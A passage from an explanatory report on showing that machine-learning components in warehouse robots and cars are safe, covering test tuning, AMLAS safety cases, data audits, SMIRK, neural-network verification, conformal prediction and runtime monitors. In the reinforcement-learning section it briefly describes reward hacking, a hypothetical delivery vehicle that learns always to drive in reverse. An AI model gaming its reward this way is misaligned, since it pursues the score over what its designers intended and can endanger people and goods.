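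Tuning a learned component is much cheaper than reinforcing a car's structure. A company can photograph the official mannequins from every angle, add the images to its training data and retrain. The detector may then recognise the mannequin by details that no pedestrian has, such as the way its legs attach to the moving platform. This can happen without anyone intending it, because engineers who choose between versions of a detector by their results on the official test will tend to pick the one that detects the mannequin best.

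A published legal test has the same problem as a reused test set, but on a larger scale, because every manufacturer can practise on it for years before certifying a car. Passing still shows that the car stops for the mannequin, but it becomes weaker evidence that the car stops for people.

### Hiding the questions

The obvious remedy is to keep manufacturers from knowing the exact test conditions. FMVSS 127 already does this to a small degree by letting testers choose any speed within a range, any headlamp setting in daylight and any gap between 12 and 40 metres behind a braking vehicle. A car tuned to work only at 30, 40 and 50 km/h could therefore fail a test at 43 km/h.

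This kind of variation fits American law because the ranges are public. A manufacturer can test the whole range itself, and two laboratories that pick the same values should still get the same result. A regulator could also set public ranges for clothing, posture and body size. But each new range multiplies the number of combinations the manufacturer must check before it can honestly promise to pass them all. Testers also need a precise specification for each piece of clothing.

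Wholly secret scenarios would be harder to tune to, but a manufacturer cannot certify its own car against a test it has never seen. An approval authority could use them because it makes the decision itself, but it would face complaints that the results depend on luck. Suppose it draws 20 scenarios at random from a secret list of 1,000, and a car fails in 50 of the 1,000. The car will pass all 20 a little over a third of the time. If two manufacturers submitted identical cars of this kind and each got its own draw, one car would pass and the other would fail nearly half the time.

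Giving every applicant the same 20 scenarios removes that unfairness as long as the scenarios stay secret. The first company to fail will want to know why. Telling it would give it an advantage over the next applicant, but without an explanation it cannot fix the fault or challenge a mistaken result.

### Scenario catalogues

Regulators can also make the test much larger by using a scenario catalogue, an organised list of situations usually built from crash records, traffic recordings and experts' suggestions. Each entry has factors that testers can vary. To judge whether they have tested enough, testers need to measure coverage, the share of the catalogue their tests have reached.

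Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers list eight factors: the person's posture, clothing, direction and distance, the lighting, the floor, the robot's load and whatever partly hides the person. Each factor has four possible values, which gives 4⁸ or 65,536 combinations. Testing them all with a mannequin would take years. A common compromise is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each factor occurs at least once with every value of every other factor. There are 448 such pairs of values. Each run covers 28 of them, and 32 well-chosen runs are enough to cover them all.

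That is efficient if failures come from one or two factors, such as kneeling in poor light. But the eight factors form 3,584 combinations of three values, and 32 runs can cover at most half of these. A detector that misses people only when they are kneeling, lit from behind and not wearing an orange vest could easily pass a test with 100% pairwise coverage. Even if the testers included that combination, they would try it only once or twice, too few times to detect a failure that occurs one time in ten.

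Coverage also depends on which encounters the catalogue's writers thought of. Suppose the catalogue describes 99.9% of the encounters in real warehouses and the robot never fails in them. To meet its target of at most 5 failures in 100 million encounters, the robot can fail in at most one in 20,000 of the remaining 0.1%, and the catalogue contains no tests of those.

Large catalogues also reduce repeatability. Few authorities could stage thousands of scenarios on a track, so they would run most of them in simulation, and the result would then depend on which simulator they used. If each manufacturer used its own, the results would no longer be comparable. A single official simulator would restore comparability, but manufacturers could also tune their systems to its quirks.

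### Scores instead of passes

A pass-or-fail result discards most of the information from a test run. When a person steps out 1.5 metres ahead, the warehouse robot stops with 50 centimetres to spare if its detector recognises them in the first image, 30 centimetres after one miss, and 10 after two. All three runs count as passes, but testers who record the distances can see how often the detector came close to failing.

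Suppose a detector misses one image in 1,000, and the robot completes 600 runs without touching the mannequin but in one of them stops with 10 centimetres to spare. If misses were independent, two in a row would happen about once in a million encounters. One stop that close in 600 runs would therefore be a strong warning that misses persist from one image to the next, and engineers would have it without waiting for a collision.

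Graded results also suit consumer ratings, where a better car can earn a better score. They are harder to use in law, because someone has to decide how to combine the grades. The pedestrian tests in FMVSS 127 cover twelve combinations of movement and lighting. If each counted equally, a car that passed every test except the one with an adult crossing in the dark on low beams, and hit the pedestrian every time in that one, would score 92%. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum for each combination, but each minimum is another pass mark, and manufacturers will argue over it as they argued over "no contact".

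### Keeping the test up to date

The failures involving reflective clothing, school buses and construction zones all suggest adding each new failure to the test. This makes the test more relevant, and it is the only one of these repairs that draws on situations the test's writers did not foresee. Other companies' cars would then have to handle a situation that only one company's cars had failed to handle.

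A fixed performance test can serve as a legal standard, but it takes a long time to put in place. NHTSA began researching pedestrian emergency braking in 2011, published a draft test procedure in 2019, proposed the rule in 2023 and adopted it in 2024. Manufacturers must comply in 2029, or in 2031 if the extension is approved. In the eighteen or more years between the first research and a binding test, a manufacturer may replace its detector many times. IIHS and other rating bodies can change their tests faster because manufacturers don't have to pass them to sell a car.

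If the test changes often, results from different years stop being comparable, and a company that designed a car for one edition may find that a stricter one applies by the time the car is ready. A legislature could reduce the delay by setting the method for choosing scenarios in law and letting the agency update the list. American manufacturers could object that they would no longer know, when designing a car, which test it would have to pass. The UN's 2026 rules largely avoid this dispute by relying on safety cases instead of numerical pass marks, so somebody has to judge each manufacturer's argument.

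## What can control of the training data and process show?

A manufacturer arguing that its product is safe can offer evidence about how it made the learned component. The National Academies write that such components "are specified by their training data", so an engineer can write requirements for the data and an assessor can check whether the data meet them. This check can show which conditions the manufacturer considered and whether the network had any examples of them to learn from. It cannot establish what the network learned, since the fifty networks in the Google experiment were trained on identical images and still differed.

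*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes one method, from the University of York, for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The method has six stages, and at the end of each, engineers fill in a template for one part of the safety case.

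### The six stages of AMLAS

In the first stage, scoping, the engineers describe the robot, the warehouse and the detector's job, and list the safety requirements that fall to the detector, without yet mentioning networks. For the warehouse robot, the main requirement is that the detector must report a person in the path early enough for the robot to stop, in all but 5 of every 100 million encounters. If a laser scanner also detects people, the engineers can set a less strict requirement for the detector. These documents support the argument's top-level claim that the detector meets its share of the safety requirements in the environment described. The engineers must also state that this claim assumes the wider safety work has identified the right requirements.

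Next, the engineers translate the requirements into terms that apply to a network. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the requirement to locate pedestrians correctly becomes a rule that each box the network draws around a person may be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. The engineers need at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, meaning the range of conditions in which the performance must hold. Experts then review the translation, or the engineers test it in simulation. The requirements and the review or test results support the claim that a network meeting the requirements would do its part in keeping people safe. A bad translation undermines every later step. For the warehouse robot, a limit of one missed image in 1,000 would be a bad translation because it does not limit how long a miss may persist.

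The third stage, data management, produces a list of data requirements, a report justifying them, the data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them. Together these support the claim that the data are good enough to train and test the detector.

In the fourth stage, model learning, the developers train candidate networks and test them on data they set aside. They record each choice and the reason for it in a development log. The log and test results support the claim that they developed the network competently. Often several candidates meet the requirements, and the developers must choose between them by weighing failures to detect people against unnecessary stops.

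People who did not develop the network carry out the fifth stage, verification, using data that the developers have never seen. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) advise choosing these data "using an adversarial mindset", with more of the difficult cases than the robot would normally meet. The results support the claim that the network meets its requirements on new inputs.

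Finally, in deployment, the engineers install the network on the robot and test the two together. Paterson and colleagues describe a vehicle whose small onboard computer needs a compressed network with less precise parameters. The compressed network may perform worse, so the engineers repeat the verification tests on the actual hardware. They also keep a log of the assumptions that must stay true in use. The log and the test results support the claim that the detector still meets its requirements in the finished machine.

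Engineers often have to go back a stage. If verification reveals a weakness, they may need more data, or they may find that a requirement was wrong.

### Finding the crouching picker

AMLAS sorts data requirements under four headings. For the warehouse robot's person detector, the engineers might write:

- Relevance: every image shall come from the robot's model of camera, mounted at the robot's height, in a working warehouse.
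- Completeness: the data shall include at least 300 separate encounters for every combination of posture and lighting in the operating domain.
- Accuracy: every person in an image shall have a box that encloses the whole body and is at most 10% larger than necessary.
- Balance: a fifth of the images shall show no person, and half of those shall show something easily mistaken for one, such as a coat on a hook.

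The engineers can decide which postures and lighting to include by using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from chemical plants. A group goes through the design and applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to data, where "no" might lead the group to notice that the images include no pedestrians at night. In the warehouse, "less light" could lead someone to point out that staff restock the bottom shelves at night, with half the lamps off. The engineers then also have to correct the description of the operating domain, which said only "normal lighting".

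They then count what they have. Suppose their 100,000 images include 20,000 separate encounters with people:

| Posture | Normal light | Dim light | Light from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 14,600 | 1,450 | 1,100 |
| Bending | 1,900 | 160 | 120 |
| Crouching or kneeling | 620 | 6 | 44 |

The data include 670 encounters with people crouching and 1,616 in dim light, but only six with people crouching in dim light, because the company recorded mostly during the day. Separate totals for posture and lighting would have hidden this shortage. Three other combinations also fall short of 300 encounters.

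The table counts encounters because a count of images would be too easy to satisfy. At ten images a second, five minutes of one person crouching yields 3,000 nearly identical images. For a similar reason, the engineers should keep each encounter, and preferably each warehouse, within a single data set. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on two public collections of driving data in which the same streets appear in both the training and test data. When researchers separated the data by location, measured performance dropped significantly.

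The team records 294 more encounters with people crouching on night shifts, brings the other three combinations up to 300 as well, and retrains the detector. To simulate dim light, it could instead darken existing images by computer, which is cheaper, but darkening alone doesn't reproduce the extra noise a real camera produces in the dark. After retraining, the team has to repeat all its other tests.

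The data now meet the completeness requirement, but the engineers still don't know whether the detector recognises people crouching in dim light. Suppose the old detector reacted too late in 18 of 100 staged encounters with such people, and the new one in none of another 100. The new detector is better, but by the 3 ÷ n rule it may still fail in up to 3% of these encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 is of this kind, the robot could fail dangerously 600 times as often as its target allows. Supporting the target for this situation alone would take 60,000 staged encounters without a failure. The figure of 300 in the data requirement is a judgement about how many examples the detector needs to learn from, and has no direct connection to the target.

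### ISO/PAS 8800 and a stop-sign detector

ISO/PAS 8800 is a published specification of a similar process for road vehicles. Of two older, related standards, ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a software bug or a broken chip, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), engineers first divide the system, applying ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI parts and ISO 26262 to the rest.

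*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked case for the British Standards Institution (BSI), lists several duties concerning data that the specification adds. The maker must analyse its data sets for shortcomings that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and trace each data requirement to the safety requirement it serves. If the component meets its requirements only in some conditions, the maker must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can restrict where it drives or add another safeguard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that the requirements should also draw on weaknesses discovered in operation.

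ISO/PAS 8800 also names properties that data should have, including independence between data sets. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm regard existing standards as high-level guidance and propose measurable requirements to go with them. One is that a data set must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. Another is that no more than 70% of a pedestrian may be hidden. An inspector can check both easily, but a data set could meet the second without including anyone who is 80% hidden, even though drivers encounter such pedestrians.

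Hawkins's case concerns a stop-sign detector. It must find the sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it, place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and keep false detections below a limit. Hawkins replaces these three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well a detector's reports stay correct as engineers lower the threshold to find more signs. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box enough.

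Hawkins says the maker must justify the choice of 0.90, which is hard. A detector that finds 90% of signs, never finds the other 10% and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of about 0.90. It meets the new requirement but fails the original one, which allowed it to miss only 5% of signs.

The detector must also reach 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction. The team starts with about 52,000 images of 43 classes of German road sign and removes images of signs that Britain does not use. The remaining images are relevant, but they do not cover British signs that have no German counterpart. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. It checks a sample of the AI-generated images.

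One data requirement is to have images of every viable combination of the six conditions. Each condition has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if the team needs each one for all 43 classes of sign. Some combinations cannot occur, but the full set of 52,000 images would still not include one for every viable combination in every class. The shortfall would grow quickly with more conditions.

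In verification, the chosen network's score stays above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches a level of 0.5. To use this result, an assessor has to know how thick a real fog that level represents and whether the network responds to real fog the same way.

### SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, published with the software and data so that outsiders can check it. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that brakes a car to avoid hitting pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data. If the image passes both checks and a few simple rules, the car brakes.

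The researchers limited the operating domain to a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, the safety case needed 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. It covers only upright pedestrians, which excludes people sitting or lying on the road. A maker can legitimately limit the domain this way, but the limit protects people only if the car stays where nobody sits or lies on the road.

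The researchers generated 4,928 scenarios with eight simulated people, varying speed, direction and distance. They used three for development, two for internal tests and three for verification. The only child was in the verification set, so the training data contained no children. With the anomaly detector running, SMIRK still detected the child in 99.4% of images within 80 metres. This is good evidence that the network could detect an unfamiliar person, though only among figures from the same simulator.

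The verification team also reported results for separate groups of images. Pedestrians partly outside the camera's view appeared in 1,031 of about 209,000 images, and the network missed 165 of them, or 16%. Across all images, it also missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres, so most or all of these may have been partly out of view. Its miss rate within 50 metres was 0.18%, below the permitted 7%. Adding the anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23 but raised the miss rate within 50 metres to 3.2%, because the detector rejected some real pedestrians.

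Unlike many detectors, SMIRK has a requirement on persistent misses. The system may miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences. In the results, however, the researchers raise this limit to 3%. The measured figure with the anomaly detector was 2.3%, which meets the looser limit but not the original requirement, yet the researchers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the researchers published the whole safety case.

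In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h and barely slowed before impact. Both collisions still count as passes because the requirement is only to start braking.

Borg and colleagues warn that a simulator provides little variety in anything other than pedestrians. A simulated scene contains only what someone has put in it, whereas a real roadside is full of unplanned objects.

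### Learning by trial and error

AMLAS assumes that engineers can collect the training data before training begins. In reinforcement learning, a component instead generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to this case as AMLAS-RL. Engineers write three plans, for training, internal testing and verification, instead of preparing three data sets. The four headings for data then apply mainly to the simulator and the situations it presents.

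The engineers must also record the reward function, the formula that calculates the reward. A component may learn to collect reward in a way its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues imagine a delivery vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could endanger its load.

Imrie and colleagues' simulated vehicle must reach a goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In 500 random trials by a separate verification team, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time, averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 5.4% of missions. The team accepted these results, then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of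 its three requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage.

The targeted trials were a good idea, but the general trials did not fully support the team's conclusions. With 500 trials, a measured success rate of 60.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. An average of 15.5 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

### Gaps in the evidence

The method depends on people thinking of the right conditions. The engineers found the crouching picker because someone knew about the night shift. If nobody had mentioned it, their table would have had no column for dim light, and every remaining cell could have met the requirement. Paterson and colleagues report that users of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer found a hazard its designers had missed: the system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

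A National Academies committee found that engineers lack tools for specifying data requirements and for collecting data to meet them. Most machine-learning work starts with existing data. The committee asks whether a method could identify the ways in which a data set varies too little, or estimate how many kinds of object are missing from it. Such a method might let engineers discover from the data itself that, for example, it includes too few scenes in dim light.

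The committee also wants practical ways to detect shortcuts, such as relying on orange vests to recognize people. Engineers who suspect this shortcut can add images of people without vests, but they cannot do the same for shortcuts they have not thought of. Very few safety-critical uses have public data sets for comparing methods. The committee would like many more, each divided into scenarios with an estimate of how severe the harm could be in each.

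There is also little evidence that following the process lowers failure rates. SMIRK and the BSI case show that a team can carry out the steps, but neither compares the result with a component developed another way. Paterson and colleagues describe the published studies as evidence that the method is applicable, and they list how to justify the four data headings from a safety perspective as an open question. These gaps matter because the Bayesian calculation that can shorten a test needs prior confidence, and nobody can yet say how much of that confidence a good data audit would justify.

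An audit is still useful. Counting the encounters took far less work than testing the robot in 60 million of them, and it revealed a weakness that a long daytime test would have missed. If the robot later hits someone, investigators can also check whether the training data included anyone in that position.

### Networks that arrive already trained

Many developers start with a network that another company has trained on a huge collection of images and text from the internet. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not for generative models, such as large language models.

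The problem arises on a small scale in the BSI case. Its network starts with parameters from a system for autonomous trucks, on the grounds that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. The five data requirements apply to the new images of road signs, but the truck data may still affect how the network behaves. SMIRK avoids this by training its network from scratch.

With internet-scale data, the robot's maker usually cannot inspect the images at all. Few will come from a camera at the height of a warehouse robot, and nobody can count how many show a person crouching in dim light. The collection may still contain far more postures, clothes and lighting conditions than any company could record itself. The National Academies ask how well such training reduces the risk from unfamiliar objects, and leave the question open. In the Google experiment, networks first trained on a larger collection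 still diverged on altered images.

The maker can still apply AMLAS to the fine-tuning data, and the stages for scoping, requirements, verification and deployment need little change. Verification then has to provide more of the evidence, and it has a new weakness because the test images may already have been in the internet collection. Abbaspour and colleagues mention early methods for detecting such overlap. As a simpler precaution, the maker can record its verification images in its own warehouses after the supplier has finished training the network, and keep them off the internet.

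## Can proofs or safeguards around the component fill the gap?

Tests and data audits cover only the inputs that people have tried or collected, but a mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, even an infinite one. If no proof is available, engineers can add a simpler part that prevents harm when the component fails.

### What a proof would state

A property of a network f usually takes this form:

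for every x in X, f(x) is in S

X is a set of inputs, and S is the set of outputs that count as safe. Suppose the warehouse robot had a second, small network that calculated a braking force from the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest person. X could be every speed up to 2 metres per second combined with every distance up to 1.5 metres, and S could be full braking. A proof would cover every combination in X, including those that testers would miss even if they tried a million.

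A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof by searching for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside S. If it finds one, the engineers have a definite failure to repair. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. It can also run out of time before doing either.

### Bounding layers and splitting cases

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs. Each one computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. For any given combination of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

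Verifiers avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. They start with the range of each input, work out the range of each unit in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the output's whole range is safe, the proof is complete.

A network with two units shows how this works and where it falls short. Its input x is the robot's offset from the centre of an aisle, between −1 and 1 metre, with negative values to the left. Its units and output are:

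a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

The output y is the robot's distance from the centre, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the calculated range of y is 0 to 2. This range is too wide because the calculation allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which no value of x can cause.

The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0, and if x is negative, a is 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds. One split settled both units, and a single split can also settle several units in larger networks.

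### Proofs about an aircraft-avoidance system

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also built a verifier fast enough to be useful. It begins with trial values that may break some units' rules, repairs the broken units one at a time, and splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often settled the rest.

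They tried it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The designers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes and were exploring whether 45 networks, needing less than 3 megabytes, could replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left".

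Katz and colleagues checked 42 networks and proved that none of them ever advises "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. They also tried to prove, for 45 networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They succeeded for 41, in about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four.

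Some properties turned out to be false. The verifier found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct this by retraining. Another property failed for 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the property had been stricter than safety required. A verifier cannot detect that a property is too strict or, more dangerously, too weak.

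The researchers also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advice. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds for the smallest range of changes and about four hours for a range ten times as wide.

These proofs cover the advice the networks give. To show that an aircraft following that advice would avoid a collision, engineers also need a proof about how the aircraft move. The verifier's arithmetic also introduced rounding errors. The researchers measured and limited these errors but could not rule out that they led to wrong results.

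### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, where each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 7 tools and 16 main sets of questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main sets. The 2026 sets still include the ACAS Xu questions, now with a limit of about two minutes each.

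The best tool in 2026 settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, settled 3,108. Contributors often choose questions that are difficult but feasible within the time limits, so the 94% does not show how many of a robot maker's questions a verifier could answer.

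The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, far more than the ACAS Xu networks. For this network, the verifier must determine whether slight changes to one, several or all pixels of a photograph can change its classification. The properties tested on smaller networks can be more ambitious. One set covers nine control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the machine's state. The verifier must show, for every state in a bounded range, that the machine obeys its safety limits and that it stays inside a safe region once it enters.

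Two sets of questions are close to the warehouse robot's problem. One uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a high-definition image has about 770 times as many pixels. The property to be proved is that at least one of the detector's boxes still identifies the same object, with a high enough score, after any small change to the pixels. The other set concerns indoor robots whose cameras move slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. The warehouse robot travels 20 centimetres between images, which is 20,000 times as far.

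Developers can train networks to resist larger changes, but the networks may become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. A network trained to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255 classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, and the verifier proved the result secure for 66%. A network of the same design, trained for 8 steps, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier proved the result secure for 35%.

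An assessor also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The organisers would eventually like every tool to output proofs that another program can check. Rounding is still a problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network on a robot's computer rounds its calculations.

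### Why nobody can write "recognises every person"

The ACAS Xu properties are meaningful because each input number represents a physical quantity. "Directly ahead" is a range of angles, and "distant" is a range of distances. The person detector's inputs are brightness values, and nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. An engineer therefore cannot define X as every image with a person in the robot's path, since a formula that did so would itself be a perfect person detector.

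An engineer can specify that the component must detect a picker in every image whose pixels are all within a few brightness steps of one particular photograph. A proof of this covers an enormous number of images, but nearly all of them look the same to a human. If the picker bends down, most of the pixels around them change by far more than the permitted amount, and the proof no longer applies. The engineer could repeat the proof for 100,000 photographs, but most of the images the robot will encounter would still not be covered.

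Bloomfield and Rushby similarly object that assurance requires accurate perception, and a network that resists small changes to its input can still be inaccurate. For example, a verifier might prove that a detector misses a kneeling picker in every image close to a given photograph.

Engineers can get around the problem by attaching an image generator to the network. The generator is a learned network that produces an image from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle. The combined network then has only those numbers as inputs, so engineers can state a property in terms of them. Ladner and colleagues describe verification problems of this kind, including a set for a camera-based controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The combined network's four inputs there are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof would cover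 every image the generator can produce from inputs within the stated ranges. Engineers would still have to show that real camera images are among them, which is the same difficulty they have with simulators.

### A statistical guarantee instead of a proof

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee without requiring anyone to define a person or analyse the network. It chooses a threshold using new examples with known answers, called a calibration set.

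For the warehouse robot, engineers might record 999 encounters with people. For each one they note the highest score the detector gave the person while the robot still had time to stop, counting no detection as zero. They sort these scores and set the braking threshold at the tenth lowest, say 0.12. The next person's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, if the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores:

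P(miss) ≤ k ÷ (n + 1)

The guarantee holds for any detector, however opaque, but a poor detector makes the robot less useful. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.12 will make the robot stop for cartons more often. If the detector drew no box around ten of the 999 people, the threshold would be zero and the robot could never move.

The 1% miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. About one set in fifteen would, by chance, produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1.5%. The 1% is an average over people too, so the detector could miss everyone who kneels if kneeling people make up less than 1% of encounters.

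Researchers are applying the method to harder tasks. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) applies it to object detectors, and one tool in the 2026 verification competition includes a conformal method because it works better on large networks and large sets of inputs. The method is less helpful when targets are very strict. To guarantee at most 5 misses in 100 million, the engineers would need at least 20 million calibration encounters, a third of the number needed for a direct test.

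The guarantee assumes that the calibration encounters and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the robot still misses people crouching in dim light, who account for 1% of encounters at the calibration site. If they account for 10% at a customer's site with a night shift, the robot will miss 10% of people there with the same detector and threshold. The engineers could recalibrate at each site, which would take one robot about 50 hours at 20 encounters an hour. But they would have to repeat this whenever conditions changed, and they would need a reliable record of who was there.

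### Letting a simple part overrule the learned one

If neither method can show that the detector is good enough, engineers can try to limit the harm its mistakes cause. They can add a runtime monitor, a separate part of the robot that watches the learned component or the surroundings. The learned component controls the robot most of the time, but the monitor can override it and trigger a safe action.

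The laser scanner that stops the robot for any object within 1.5 metres is one such monitor. It sweeps a beam across the area ahead, and a simple safety controller applies the brakes regardless of what the rest of the software commands. The robot needs one metre to stop, so the scanner and controller have a quarter of a second to react. Standards for industrial robots require protective stops. Engineers can assure the scanner, controller and brakes by conventional methods because none of them uses machine learning.

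Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish monitors that work without machine learning from those that depend on it. In their example of the first kind, a drone must stay inside a permitted block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can determine when the drone is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage". Designers can sometimes change the task to make this possible, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own fenced track.

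A monitor of the second kind may check a self-driving car's planned movements against the positions of nearby pedestrians. The rules for safe distances can be simple and thoroughly verified, but if a learned component supplies the positions and misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path through that pedestrian. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between an overhead robot and a human operator against limits derived from robot safety standards. A simulator can supply the operator's exact position, but in a real warehouse a sensor has to detect it.

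### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector fails dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and its scanner once in 100,000. The target is 5 failures in 100 million encounters, or one in 20 million, so neither is good enough alone. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same encounter is:

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 1 in a billion

This is fifty times better than the target. But some circumstances can defeat both. A picker lying on the floor may be below the scanner's beam and in a position that was absent from the detector's training data. A collision with a forklift may bend the bracket that holds both sensors. Safety engineers call these common-cause failures. If β (beta) is the share of the scanner's failures that have such a cause, the probability that both fail is:

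β × (scanner's rate) + (1 − β) × (scanner's rate) × (detector's rate)

With β at 1%, the first term is 1 in 10 million and the second adds almost nothing.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failures | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 in 10,000 encounters | 2,000 times too many |
| Scanner alone | 1 in 100,000 | 200 times too many |
| Both, independent | 1 in 1 billion | 50 times better |
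| Both, 1% of scanner failures shared | 1 in 10 million | Twice too many |

A shared cause behind one scanner failure in a hundred therefore makes the result a hundred times worse. Making the detector ten times better would barely help, because its rate appears only in the second term. To meet the target, the engineers would have to reduce β to about 0.5%. The calculation also assumes perfect brakes, but a brake failure would defeat both the detector and the scanner.

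Showing by observation that β is below 0.5% is as hard as testing the whole robot. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the engineers would need to see about 600 scanner failures, none of them from a shared cause. The scanner fails once in 100,000 encounters, so this would take 60 million encounters, the same number a direct test requires. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have no feasible way to validate independence, though they can establish modest confidence in it and detect signs that it is absent.

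For the warehouse robot, they could do this by deliberately causing scanner failures. They might stage 600 encounters with people lying below the beam or wearing material that reflects it poorly, and check that the detector recognises the person every time. This would take days instead of decades, but would cover only the causes they had thought of. They could also give each sensor its own mounting and power supply.

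Adding a second learned detector is another option. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that groups of different perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. But it is difficult to estimate how much more reliable a given group is, because some scenes are hard for all its members. One example is a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a robotaxi, which then dragged the victim for several yards. Few training or test sets would have included anything like it.

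### Monitors for unfamiliar images

Some runtime monitors check for signs that the learned component is in a situation it can't handle. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for Britain's defence research laboratory, divide monitoring among guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. On the warehouse robot, these might check that the lights are bright enough, the camera's images are sharp and the commanded speed is within its limit.

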